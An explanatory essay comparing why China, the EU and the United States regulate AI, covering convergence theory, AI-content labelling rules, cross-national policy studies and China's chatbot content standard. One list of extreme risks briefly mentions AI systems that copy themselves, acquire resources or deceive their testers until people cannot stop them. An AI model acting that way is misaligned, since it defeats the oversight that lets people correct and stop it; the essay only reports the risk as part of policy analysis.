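# Do Countries Regulate AI for the Same Reasons? Shared and Distinct Goals in National AI Safety Rules

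## What it means for two countries to regulate AI for the same reason

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws, administrative rules and official standards that governments use to control how people build, sell and use AI systems. Most of it is recent. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until 2028. China's ministries have issued separate rules since 2022 for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, which writes text and makes images, but the country has no single AI law. In the United States, much of the binding law comes from the states, especially California, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute.

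Lawmakers in China, the EU and California have made some of the same demands. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for AI ethics rules and stronger risk assessment. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to mitigate risks. Officials in Beijing, Brussels and Sacramento would all describe this as making AI safe, though their political systems are based on different ideas of a good society. Xiaotong Sun's University of Turku comparison of the three jurisdictions, *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of the EU as rights-oriented, the United States as market-driven and China as state-led.

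Either these governments share a concern, or they have different concerns that happen to produce similar rules. The wording of the rules often fits both explanations, partly because their key terms are ambiguous.

### Whose values?

Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour fit chosen values, but the term does not specify whose. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) distinguishes two senses that policy documents often treat as one. In technical alignment, a system faithfully carries out its operators' intentions. In sociotechnical alignment, the system, the organisation that runs it and the institutions around them serve the values of the society they affect.

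Wa Nkongolo argues that technical alignment does not guarantee sociotechnical alignment, using commercial examples: Facebook's recommendation algorithms, Amazon's hiring software, and credit scoring. The Facebook case illustrates this well, because an algorithm that is built to keep people clicking and succeeds has done what its owner wanted, whatever the effect on its users. The Amazon case fits less well. The company abandoned its tool after finding that it marked down women's applications, which nobody had asked for, so the tool was neither technically nor sociotechnically aligned.

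A government can want an AI system to do what its user intends, or to conform to official values, without wanting both. Official values here are those a government has written into its rules for what AI systems may say or do. A defence ministry that buys a targeting system wants it to obey commanders, whether or not the public approves of the use. A regulator who makes chatbots refuse certain subjects wants them to conform to official values, and achieves this by overriding what the user intends. A crude keyword filter on the model's output may be enough for that, even if no one knows how to make the model itself follow instructions reliably.

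Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is a failure of technical alignment. Two governments with nothing else in common can both want to prevent it, because neither can rely on a system that no one controls to serve its values. Their agreement on human control is therefore weak evidence that they share values.

Official values may also differ from a society's values. Wa Nkongolo describes China's approach as "controlled care", in which the state protects consumers from algorithmic harm while keeping ideological control, and proposes that citizens' assemblies help write the principles that AI systems must obey. In China or anywhere else, a rule issued by ministries is much better evidence of what the ministries want than of what the public wants.

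### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually suggests protection from accidents and malfunctions, and security suggests protection from attackers or threats to the state. Chinese uses *anquan* for food safety (*shipin anquan*), cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). Translators have to pick one English word each time, and their choice influences which kind of danger readers think a rule is meant to address.

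China's rules on labelling AI-generated content show how translation can obscure a rule's purpose. Article 12 refers to "safety assessments" in the English version in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Chinese phrase is *anquan pinggu*, which translators of other Chinese internet rules usually render as "security assessment". An English reader will probably take "safety assessment" to mean engineers testing for faults, and "security assessment" to mean officials looking for threats. The second is closer to the practice, because the duty falls on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The title of the accompanying technical standard, GB 45438-2025, begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).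 The Chinese scheme therefore places labels under cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*), though an English reader might think of them as consumer information.

The English term "AI safety" is also often narrower than the Chinese term AI *anquan*. Many English-speaking researchers use "AI safety" chiefly for loss of control and catastrophic accidents or misuse. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean those dangers, fraud, politically unwelcome content, or all of them. Two delegations can therefore sign the same statement about AI safety but understand its scope differently.

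The word *anquan* is weak evidence of a rule's purpose, though. Like the German *Sicherheit*, it can mean either safety or security, and the German word doesn't imply that product inspectors are protecting the state. *Anquan* is compatible with a political purpose, but whether a particular rule has one depends on the rule's content.

### What can become alike

Political scientists have long studied why countries adopt similar policies. Colin Bennett came to the subject from data protection, where earlier research had found European and American law growing alike by different routes. Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, complained that scholars used "convergence" loosely, and distinguished five things that can converge:

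- **Goals**: governments come to want to deal with the same problem.
- **Content**: their statutes, regulations and court rulings come to resemble one another.
- **Instruments**: they use the same regulatory tools, such as a ban, a licence, a test, a label or a duty to report.
- **Outcomes**: their policies have similar effects once officials carry them out.
- **Style**: they make policy in a similar way, for example by consensus or by conflict, ahead of trouble or after it.

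Countries can be alike in some of these respects and differ in others. In style, for instance, the EU drew up its code of practice for general-purpose AI with nearly 1,000 participants, while China proceeds by what the University of Turku post calls "small steps and targeted cuts", coordinated among ministries. Neither procedure determines what the resulting rules require. Strunz, Gawel and colleagues (2017), in *Policy convergence as a multifaceted concept*, found a similar mix within EU renewable energy policy. Members' choice of support tools converged for a time, their shares of renewable energy converged under certain conditions, and their public research subsidies diverged, so whether EU policy appears to converge depends on which of these is measured.

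Convergence also happens over time. *Cross-national policy convergence* (Knill, 2005) defines it as any increase, over a given period, in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a set of jurisdictions, so policies that are similar at a single moment only overlap. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which shows how widely values spread around their average. If it falls between two dates, the policies have converged. Suppose three countries require AI companies to keep records for 2, 6 and 10 months, and some years later for 5, 6 and 7 months. The standard deviation has dropped from about 3.3 to 0.8, while the average has stayed at six. If the periods had instead moved to 8, 12 and 16 months, all three countries would have become stricter without converging, because the spread would be unchanged. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*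 (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) treats that case separately, as common movement in the same direction.

Other measures can lead to different conclusions. Knill lists one that tracks each country's distance from a model, which would suit a study of whether national laws are moving towards the AI Act. Another tracks whether laggards are catching up with leaders, which can happen even if the spread across all countries does not shrink.

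None of these measures shows why a government acted. Governments can adopt similar rules without paying attention to one another, as Knill points out, and they can also do so while wanting different things. Elite sport is a clear example. Houlihan observes in *Sport policy convergence* that countries have spent heavily on it in similar ways but for quite different reasons. A comparison of budgets and training centres would have shown similar programmes in East Germany, Canada, Australia and China. But East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition, Canada a stronger national identity, Australia parity with its former imperial ruler, and China confirmation of its standing as a world power.

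There is some reason to expect this pattern in AI policy too. Knill reports an argument by the political scientist Peter Hall that policy tools and their settings change more easily than the ideas behind them, since a government can borrow a tool without changing its beliefs. Other convergence researchers dispute this. If Hall is right, we should expect to see two countries using the same tool even where their underlying ideas still differ. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) uses the phrase "divergence within convergence" for a related pattern, in which governments adopt the same high-level language but differ over how to put it into practice.

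### How to infer a goal from a rule

A rule's stated goal is the reason the government gives for it. This goal is worth considering first because it is sometimes the true one and because officials can be held to it. A rule's inferred goal is the reason that best explains what the rule requires, whom it exempts and how officials enforce it. Four questions help identify the inferred goal.

A binding duty that companies must pay to meet and a minister must defend is better evidence of a government's goals than the aspirations in a preamble. Houlihan judges a government's sincerity by whether it commits resources, which for him include law and political legitimacy as well as money, and by how quickly it implements what it has promised.

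An exemption shows where a goal stops, or where another goal outranks it. If a legislature bans companies from scanning faces in the street because scanning offends human dignity, but lets the police do it, then the legislature also considered something other than dignity.

Inspectors can only enforce what they can check, so the information a regulator collects shows what it is concerned with. Requiring companies to report how many users complained shows a concern for users, while requiring them to report how quickly they took down forbidden posts shows a concern with the posts themselves.

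Many rules forbid more than officials enforce, so the cases they choose to bring and the size of the penalties show which violations they consider most important.

These answers help identify a lawmaker's goal only where different goals would lead to different rules. A visible label on a fake video helps both viewers and the police, so a rule requiring one doesn't show which of them the lawmaker had in mind. A rule requiring a stored record of who ordered the video suggests the lawmaker was thinking of the police, because the record is of no use to viewers.

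The method's most obvious limit is that one rule can serve several goals. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the smooth working of the EU's internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, innovation, and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The market comes first partly because the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonise national rules for that market. Stated goals often reflect what a government has the authority to do as well as what it wants.

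Institutions within one government can also have different goals for AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. What the United States wants from AI regulation therefore depends on whether one means the White House, Congress or California's government. In the EU, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, but member states and the Parliament restored some of the duties the proposal would have cut and added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. China's labelling rules came from the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting authority, which have different responsibilities. The legal scholar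 Wenlong Li, whom Sun discusses alongside Bradford, objects that the three familiar labels hide rival domestic interests and the gap between legal texts and their enforcement.

It is hard to infer a government's goals from what its rules exempt or leave unenforced. Holzinger and Knill warn that the adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation. A rule may go unenforced because the government never meant it seriously or because the agency lacks staff. An exemption may reflect a principle or a concession to an industry lobby. An inferred goal is therefore a hypothesis, and it is better supported when several features of a rule suggest the same goal and no more mundane explanation accounts for them.

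### An example: labels on AI-made content

China and the EU both now require labels on AI-generated material. Their stated goals differ less sharply than a common reading suggests, which is that China wants to trace content and control rumours while the EU protects the public's right to know. Article 1 of China's Measures lists the healthy development of AI, standard labels, the lawful rights of citizens and organisations, and the public interest, and does not mention rumours. The state-run Global Times' *China releases notice requiring AI-generated content be properly labelled* presents the purpose as dealing with deepfakes and dishonesty. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) likewise reports that the rules aim to curb misinformation.

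Impersonation was clearly a concern in China. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew over 120 million views. In some of them, Lei seemed to hurl vulgar insults. He complained about such abuse at the time of the 2025 session of the national legislature, the same month the rules came out. The AI Act's preamble cites much the same concerns for the European rule, namely misinformation and manipulation at scale, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception.

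The two differ more in what they make binding. China's Measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Platforms must check for the hidden label and mark the post as AI-made if they find it. If they find none but the user declares the content synthetic, they mark it as possibly AI-made. If there is no hidden label or declaration but they detect traces of AI, they mark it as suspected. People who post AI-made content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label.

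In the EU, the duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* divides them into four obligations, covering interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and deepfakes. They have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, left them largely unchanged but allowed a delay for one. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that companies whose generators were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed, to mark their output in machine-readable form. Article 50 requires the mark to make the content detectable as artificial, but not to identify the provider.

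The provider's code in the Chinese rules is weak evidence of a policing motive, because California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 similarly requires large providers to put their own name in a hidden disclosure. Other parts of the Chinese rules are better evidence. If a user asks for content without a visible label, the provider may supply it but must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Earlier Chinese rules on synthetic media require providers to verify their users' identities, so a log can be used to identify a person. Article 12 also requires service providers to strengthen the sharing of label information to prevent and combat support for crime. None of these requirements helps a viewer judge a video. The evidence for rumour control as a motive comes less from the Measures themselves than from the earlier synthetic media rules they implement, which require providers to have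 a mechanism for refuting rumours.

The exemptions also suggest different aims. In the EU, a private person who posts a deepfake for non-professional purposes has no duty under Article 50. Work that is evidently artistic or satirical needs only a disclosure that does not spoil it. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These exemptions make sense if the aim is to keep readers from being misled without interfering with expression. They would make less sense if the aim were to account for every synthetic item in circulation. The Chinese Measures have no exemption for art, satire or edited text, and they apply to private users.

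The EU's rule is not purely about the right to know either, because it exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime and so puts police work ahead of telling the public. The EU also covers platforms through a separate law, the Digital Services Act, under which very large platforms may have to mark deepfakes prominently.

The official checks are more alike. In China, a national standard fixes the form of the labels, and app stores must examine a generative AI service's labelling materials before listing it. In the EU, the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Both sets of requirements concern whether the label works, and a working label serves either purpose.

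Punishment is harder to compare for now. China's Measures set no fines of their own, and the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations under other laws. The internet regulator ran a three-month campaign against AI misuse from April 2025, before the labelling duty began. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but the first of the article's duties took effect four months ago, and it is too early to tell which breaches European authorities will pursue.

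## What comparisons of national AI policies have found

Comparing the labelling rules meant reading two laws closely. Most researchers who compare AI policies instead collect documents from several governments and look for recurring words, topics or requirements. Some conclude that governments agree about the most serious dangers, and others that governments share little more than a vocabulary. These conclusions differ partly because the researchers chose different documents and counted different things.

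### Counting principles

The earliest studies counted the ethical principles in statements on AI, which companies, governments and international bodies published in large numbers in the late 2010s. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed these statements and found that many used the same words, such as transparency and fairness, but differed on what the words meant. For example, one statement may call for transparency so that a rejected loan applicant can appeal, and another so that an inspector can examine the software.

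*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that early reviews of this kind listed recurring principles without a formal procedure for identifying them. The study covers 13 documents that the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six by hand, software searched all 13 for groups of related words, and a team merged the results into ten themes. This procedure is more careful, but the sample provides little evidence about national goals because EU bodies wrote eight of the 13 documents and the AI Act is the only regulation among them.

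The documents also draw on one another. The G20's AI principles follow the OECD's, so counting both as signs of a consensus means counting one text twice. The AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, as Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins note in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Shared wording may only mean that drafters worked from the same source.

### The United States and China

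*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes two comparisons of American and Chinese policy. Hine and Floridi (2022) compared AI policy under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden with national and local documents from China, many available only in Chinese. They found shared aspirations, such as spreading the benefits of AI fairly, but also a tension between American democratic values and a pluralistic form of global governance. Giardini and Fritz (2024) studied legal requirements and found the two countries aligned on some technical matters, including algorithmic discrimination and cybersecurity. But the United States relied on prohibitions for certain AI systems where China relied on licences, and their standards for moderating content reflected different political priorities. In Bennett's terms, the two countries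 shared some goals but used different instruments.

Siddiqui and colleagues then made their own comparison, in which researchers fluent in both languages took 430 quotations from 44 documents and sorted them by the risk or form of governance they addressed. They graded overlap as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed but with key differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings. Among risks, overlap was strong for unreliable systems and for users being left uninformed, weak for privacy, and moderate for the rest, including bias and dangerous capabilities. Among forms of governance, it was strong only for using AI to improve safety and for bringing stakeholders together.

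Few governments would object to the items graded strong, and agreeing to them requires little. Some of the evidence is also weak. The Chinese evidence for the finding on stakeholders included lists of who wrote technical standards and nonbinding draft laws written by legal scholars.

The Chinese and American documents don't match well either. The collection has 30 documents from China and 14 from the United States. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 came from company documents, whereas 161 of the 189 American ones came from the executive branch. To a fair extent, then, the study compares Chinese firms with the American government. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. Two authors graded each case of overlap independently and settled their differences by discussion, but the team didn't formally measure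 how consistently its members coded the texts.

### Adding the European Union

Comparisons that include the EU have often relied on software. Wang and co-authors (2025) applied a structural topic model to Chinese, European and American policies. A topic model groups words that tend to appear in the same documents and estimates how much of each document each group fills. The structural version also relates those shares to facts about the document, such as which government issued it. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), Wang and co-authors found significant differences in priorities. However, a topic's share of the text measures attention, which may not match priority, because a government may write little about a subject that an older law already covers.

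Simpler counts have the same problem. *AI regulation in the EU, the US and China* (Prenga, 2024) used word frequencies and co-occurrence to describe each government's approach. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) reports that binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of mentions of regulatory approaches in Chinese documents, and cross-border data flows 32.6 per cent of mentions of global matters in European ones. These are shares of different totals, so they do not show that China cares more about legislation than the EU does. Du's collection also includes both the AI Act and China's 2017 development plan for AI. Counting mentions would rank a plan that promises legislation ten times above a statute, which is legislation but has no reason to use the word.

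In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) examined which words appear near "safety" in each government's official texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a 15-word window through the texts and scored how strongly pairs of words are associated. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both, the score is log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −log p(x,y). The score is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when neither appears without the other.

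The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan* was *wending*, "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang infer that, under the name of safety, the EU governs products that must not injure people, the United States governs systems that must perform reliably, and China governs services that must not disturb social order. They call this structural incommensurability and argue that technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

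Guo and Zhang's counts don't support such a broad conclusion. Because the window moves one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows in the whole American collection, so the finding about the American idea of safety probably rests on one sentence. The Chinese word for stability appears in 135, or about nine mentions. Working back from the published scores gives roughly 2,000 windows for the United States, 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. Biden's order, which they list among their American sources, is many times longer than 2,000 words, so most of its text seems to be missing from the analysis.

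The European result rests on about 65 mentions of "health", but the AI Act repeatedly uses the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", which puts "health" next to "safety" whatever its drafters intended. *Wending* ("stable") is also ambiguous. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to offer safe, stable and continuous service, and there the word concerns outages rather than unrest.

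Schoch's dissertation, *No Fate But What We Make* (2026), reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Guo and Zhang, who found the same words used with different meanings. It examines 37 official documents from the three governments and from international organisations, dated 2016 to 2024, and measures word choice separately from similarity of meaning. The vocabularies differed, with risk management prominent in American and European texts and leadership in innovation prominent in Chinese ones. But the underlying concepts grew closer, especially on safety, ethical principles and the need for standards.

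The methods probably account for some of this. Ranking each government's most distinctive word pairs will bring out differences. Measuring similarity in meaning will tend to find resemblance among documents that are all about regulating AI, and it may miss politically important distinctions, such as the one between "AI must not endanger the state" and "AI must not endanger the citizen." Schoch's design has the advantage of covering several years, so it can provide evidence of convergence as well as overlap.

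### National values as the explanation

Legal scholars have been more interested in why the rules differ. Kawaguchi (2025), in *National Values Matter for AI*, argues that AI regulation expresses each jurisdiction's long-held values: trust in markets and self-regulation in the United States, fundamental rights in the EU, and control of information to protect communist ideology in China. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, give a similar account based on the stories nations tell about their identity and government's proper role in technology.

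Long-held values explain lasting differences between countries better than they explain sudden changes, such as the one in American policy between 2023 and 2025. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as a move away from the market and towards state influence over the whole AI industry, which brings federal policy closer to the Chinese model. A change of president and the race with China are simpler explanations for this shift than a change in national character.

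The label "rights-based" oversimplifies the European case. Chun and colleagues report that the AI Act began as a product safety law, and that the European Parliament added fundamental rights to it despite pressure from the Commission. The Act does protect rights, but those protections reflect the outcome of a dispute inside the EU as much as a value that all of its institutions held equally. Chun and colleagues also report that mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks develop Chinese rules and revise them in rounds.

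Comparisons of national AI policies often put countries with similar political systems in different groups, which we wouldn't expect if national values determined policy. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* groups national AI strategies by theme. It places China with Japan, India, Estonia and Greece, among others. The United States is grouped with Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden, while France and Germany are in a third group with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The Hamburg research institute GIGA groups China with the United States and Britain as countries that favour growth and light regulation. That is hard to reconcile with China's binding rules on algorithms and generated content, and it suggests that groupings depend heavily on whether researchers look at industrial strategy or at controls on speech. Still, neither grouping separates democracies from authoritarian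 states.

### Agreement on four extreme risks

The case for real agreement comes from Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report that the Mumbai think tank launched in Geneva on 6 July. It covers the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, the group found all eight paying growing attention to the same extreme risks:

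- **Cyber escalation**: AI that finds software flaws and carries out attacks by itself, or that shortens the time for decisions about nuclear weapons.
- **Biological and chemical weapons**: AI that gives non-experts much of the help they would otherwise need from a specialist.
- **Mass manipulation**: influence campaigns on a scale that earlier propaganda could not reach.
- **Loss of control**: systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deceive their testers, until people can no longer stop them.

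The report uses "convergence" to describe both what governments are already doing and what the group proposes, a global compact with shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), the compact's first part would declare AI systems unacceptable if they enable weapons of mass destruction or are capable of irreversible loss of control. These prohibitions are narrower than the list of shared worries, which also includes mass manipulation.

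Founding Fuel also quotes the report as saying that some countries avoid discussing extreme risks because their perception of risk depends on how developed their AI industry is. It reports the group's conclusion that AI governance is becoming "increasingly multipolar" instead of settling on one regulatory model. The group is therefore claiming less than the report's title suggests. It thinks governments worry about the same few catastrophes and are trying similar precautions, within systems that otherwise remain different.

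GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Forbes website, sets out much of the evidence. For testing before release, it cites the AI Act, which is binding, an American framework under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, and frameworks from a Shanghai laboratory and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. All four may reflect the same worry, but a company's framework is weak evidence of what its government wants. The article counts Brazil among countries that have passed laws, while the report's executive summary describes Brazil as still developing its legislation.

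Policies agree less closely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, than they appear to. The group proposes a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations for models that need special scrutiny, and GCSP's article cites figures near 10²⁶ in South Korea and China. The AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵, a tenth of the proposed minimum. Chun and colleagues cite a report that this figure was a compromise between EU institutions that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, so it reflects negotiation as well as concern about danger.

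Ten years ago, no government had a compute threshold. Now some have thresholds, set at different levels, and others have none. By the usual statistical measure of convergence, governments have diverged, even though more of them now treat large models as a danger. Holzinger and Knill's idea of convergence as movement in the same direction describes this change better.

The documents that Siddiqui and colleagues collected in 2024 allow a rough check on the list for two of the eight jurisdictions.

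| Extreme risk | What Siddiqui and colleagues found in American and Chinese documents |
|---|---|
| Cyber escalation | Some common ground. Both mention AI as a tool for attack, but the US also fears helping rival states. |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Fairly strong overlap, though Chinese documents mention the risk less often and tend to treat it as dangerous content. |
| Mass manipulation | Concern among American AI companies and little recognition in China, where rules do cover algorithms that can sway or mobilise the public. |
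| Loss of control | Some Chinese concern, and much wider discussion in the US. |

Agreement was strongest on weapons and weakest on manipulation. One government may fear foreign interference in its elections, while another fears citizens organising through an app. Both can say they oppose mass manipulation, but they would draft different laws. The comparison is two years old, and Chinese officials and laboratories have written more about advanced AI since then, so it is a more reliable guide to early agreement than to current agreement.

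### Whether these conclusions conflict

These researchers mostly measure different things. Strategic Foresight Group asks which catastrophes governments want to prevent, and preventing those is a small part of AI policy. Kawaguchi asks what explains a jurisdiction's overall approach, including to privacy, discrimination and speech. A state can censor chatbots for ideological reasons and still fear a new pathogen for the same reason as other states. Yang and colleagues accept both that national narratives make policies diverge and that common ground remains in narrow technical areas where governments have the same practical needs. The University of Turku comparison likewise traces the three approaches to different values but finds that all three concentrate on higher-risk uses and require some transparency.

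Whether shared definitions and thresholds would produce coordination is still disputed. Guo and Zhang's argument implies that they would not, because each government would apply them to a different object. Strategic Foresight Group's compact depends on the assumption that they would.

China and the United States could both report testing AI models for chemical risks, yet disagree about which models are dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, a state-linked Chinese institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals under the heading of content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order focused on how much AI would help someone make a weapon compared with what is already on the internet. A model that repeats dangerous information from old textbooks would fail a test for forbidden content but add little to what an attacker could already find. Another model might never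 produce a forbidden sentence but still help an attacker work out why an experiment keeps failing.

Guo and Zhang identify a real obstacle, but calling it "incommensurability" overstates it. Chinese testers could add the American question to their own, and the American government could add the Chinese one, without either country changing its political system. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security during the Cold War. The two countries' institutions had less in common then than those of the United States and the European Union do now.

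### What comparing texts cannot show

Software that counts words gives a sentence about human dignity in a preamble the same weight as an article that can cost a company €15 million. People who code documents by hand can distinguish the two, and Giardini and Fritz partly do so by focusing on legal requirements. Even then, as Guo and Zhang acknowledge, policy texts describe an ideal of governance that officials may not carry out.

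Translation can make national policies look more different than they are. Guo and Zhang describe *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", as a "super-node" that joins technical safety to national security, and they take this as a sign of how the Chinese state thinks. But they treated "safety" and "security" as separate terms in the English texts. Merging them would have given the English term more connections too, and would probably have reduced the contrast. Reading documents in the original language, as Siddiqui and colleagues did, avoids mistranslation, but researchers still have to decide which Chinese and English terms count as the same.

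The choice of documents matters most for the United States, where administrations change and the states make much of the law. Siddiqui and colleagues left out subnational rules, so California does not appear in their results. GCSP's article, by contrast, relies on California and New York for its evidence of convergence on safety incident reporting. Officials may also continue a practice after they stop using the word for it. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that the second Trump administration avoids the term "safety", so a search for that term would suggest that American concern had collapsed. Yet Trump's June 2026 order, which has "security" in its title, set up the voluntary framework for government access to advanced models before release.

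A comparison can miss similarities between countries if it leaves out relevant documents. Privacy was the one risk on which Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap between the two countries. They looked largely at documents about AI, and they acknowledge that this may have hidden similarities in laws from related fields, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

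## Official values in what chatbots may say

By 2024, when Giardini and Fritz compared Chinese and American content standards, China had told developers which political values a chatbot's answers must respect, but the United States had not. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on ideological neutrality in AI that covers only the models federal agencies buy. The EU's laws on illegal content and fundamental rights limit what a chatbot may produce, but the EU has no list of approved opinions.

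### China's rules for public services

China's main text on what chatbots may say is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. Article 4 requires those who provide or use generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012 and that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. Values such as friendship are too vague to check a chatbot against, so the article also prohibits specific content. Chatbots may not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also prohibits content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred,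 violent or obscene content, and false and harmful information.

The rest of Article 4 is less distinctively Chinese. Providers must take steps against discrimination based on traits such as race, faith, sex and age. They must also respect privacy and intellectual property, and make their services more transparent and accurate.

The government softened the Measures before adopting them. The April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, prohibited content that might upset the economic order. The news site The Decoder reports that the draft also called for a government safety review of every model and included fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final version dropped those fines, limited the review to services offered to the public, and in several places requires effective measures where the draft had required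 results. Most of the political prohibitions stayed, which suggests that officials were more willing to compromise on the burden on companies than on the content.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Under these rules, a Chinese bank may run an unfiltered model for its own analysts. The exemption suggests that the government is concerned about what large numbers of people read, and doesn't consider a model with the wrong values dangerous in itself. Article 17 supports this reading, because it requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

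Article 21 leaves most penalties to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators may issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

### The test behind the rules

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, turns these values into something officials can measure. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, so a company that ignored it would put its application at risk. The title also shows how hard *anquan* is to translate. The drafters' own English version uses "security", while the Georgetown University centre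 that translated the standard chose "safety" because most of the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and providers must write test questions for each of them.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, obscenity, false information | 50 |
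| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical and mental health | 20 |
| Needs of special services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 |

The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the provider must update it monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 to check with software. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

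This pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before filtering. Providers therefore have to train the model itself to give acceptable answers and can't pass by filtering out banned words, so enforcing official values depends on some success at technical alignment. The standard also calls for a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each risk in the socialist values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

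Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and assessors expect it to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample. The other contains questions it should answer, covering China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample. The standard therefore requires a general-purpose chatbot to give acceptable answers to political questions, so it can't comply by declining to discuss politics.

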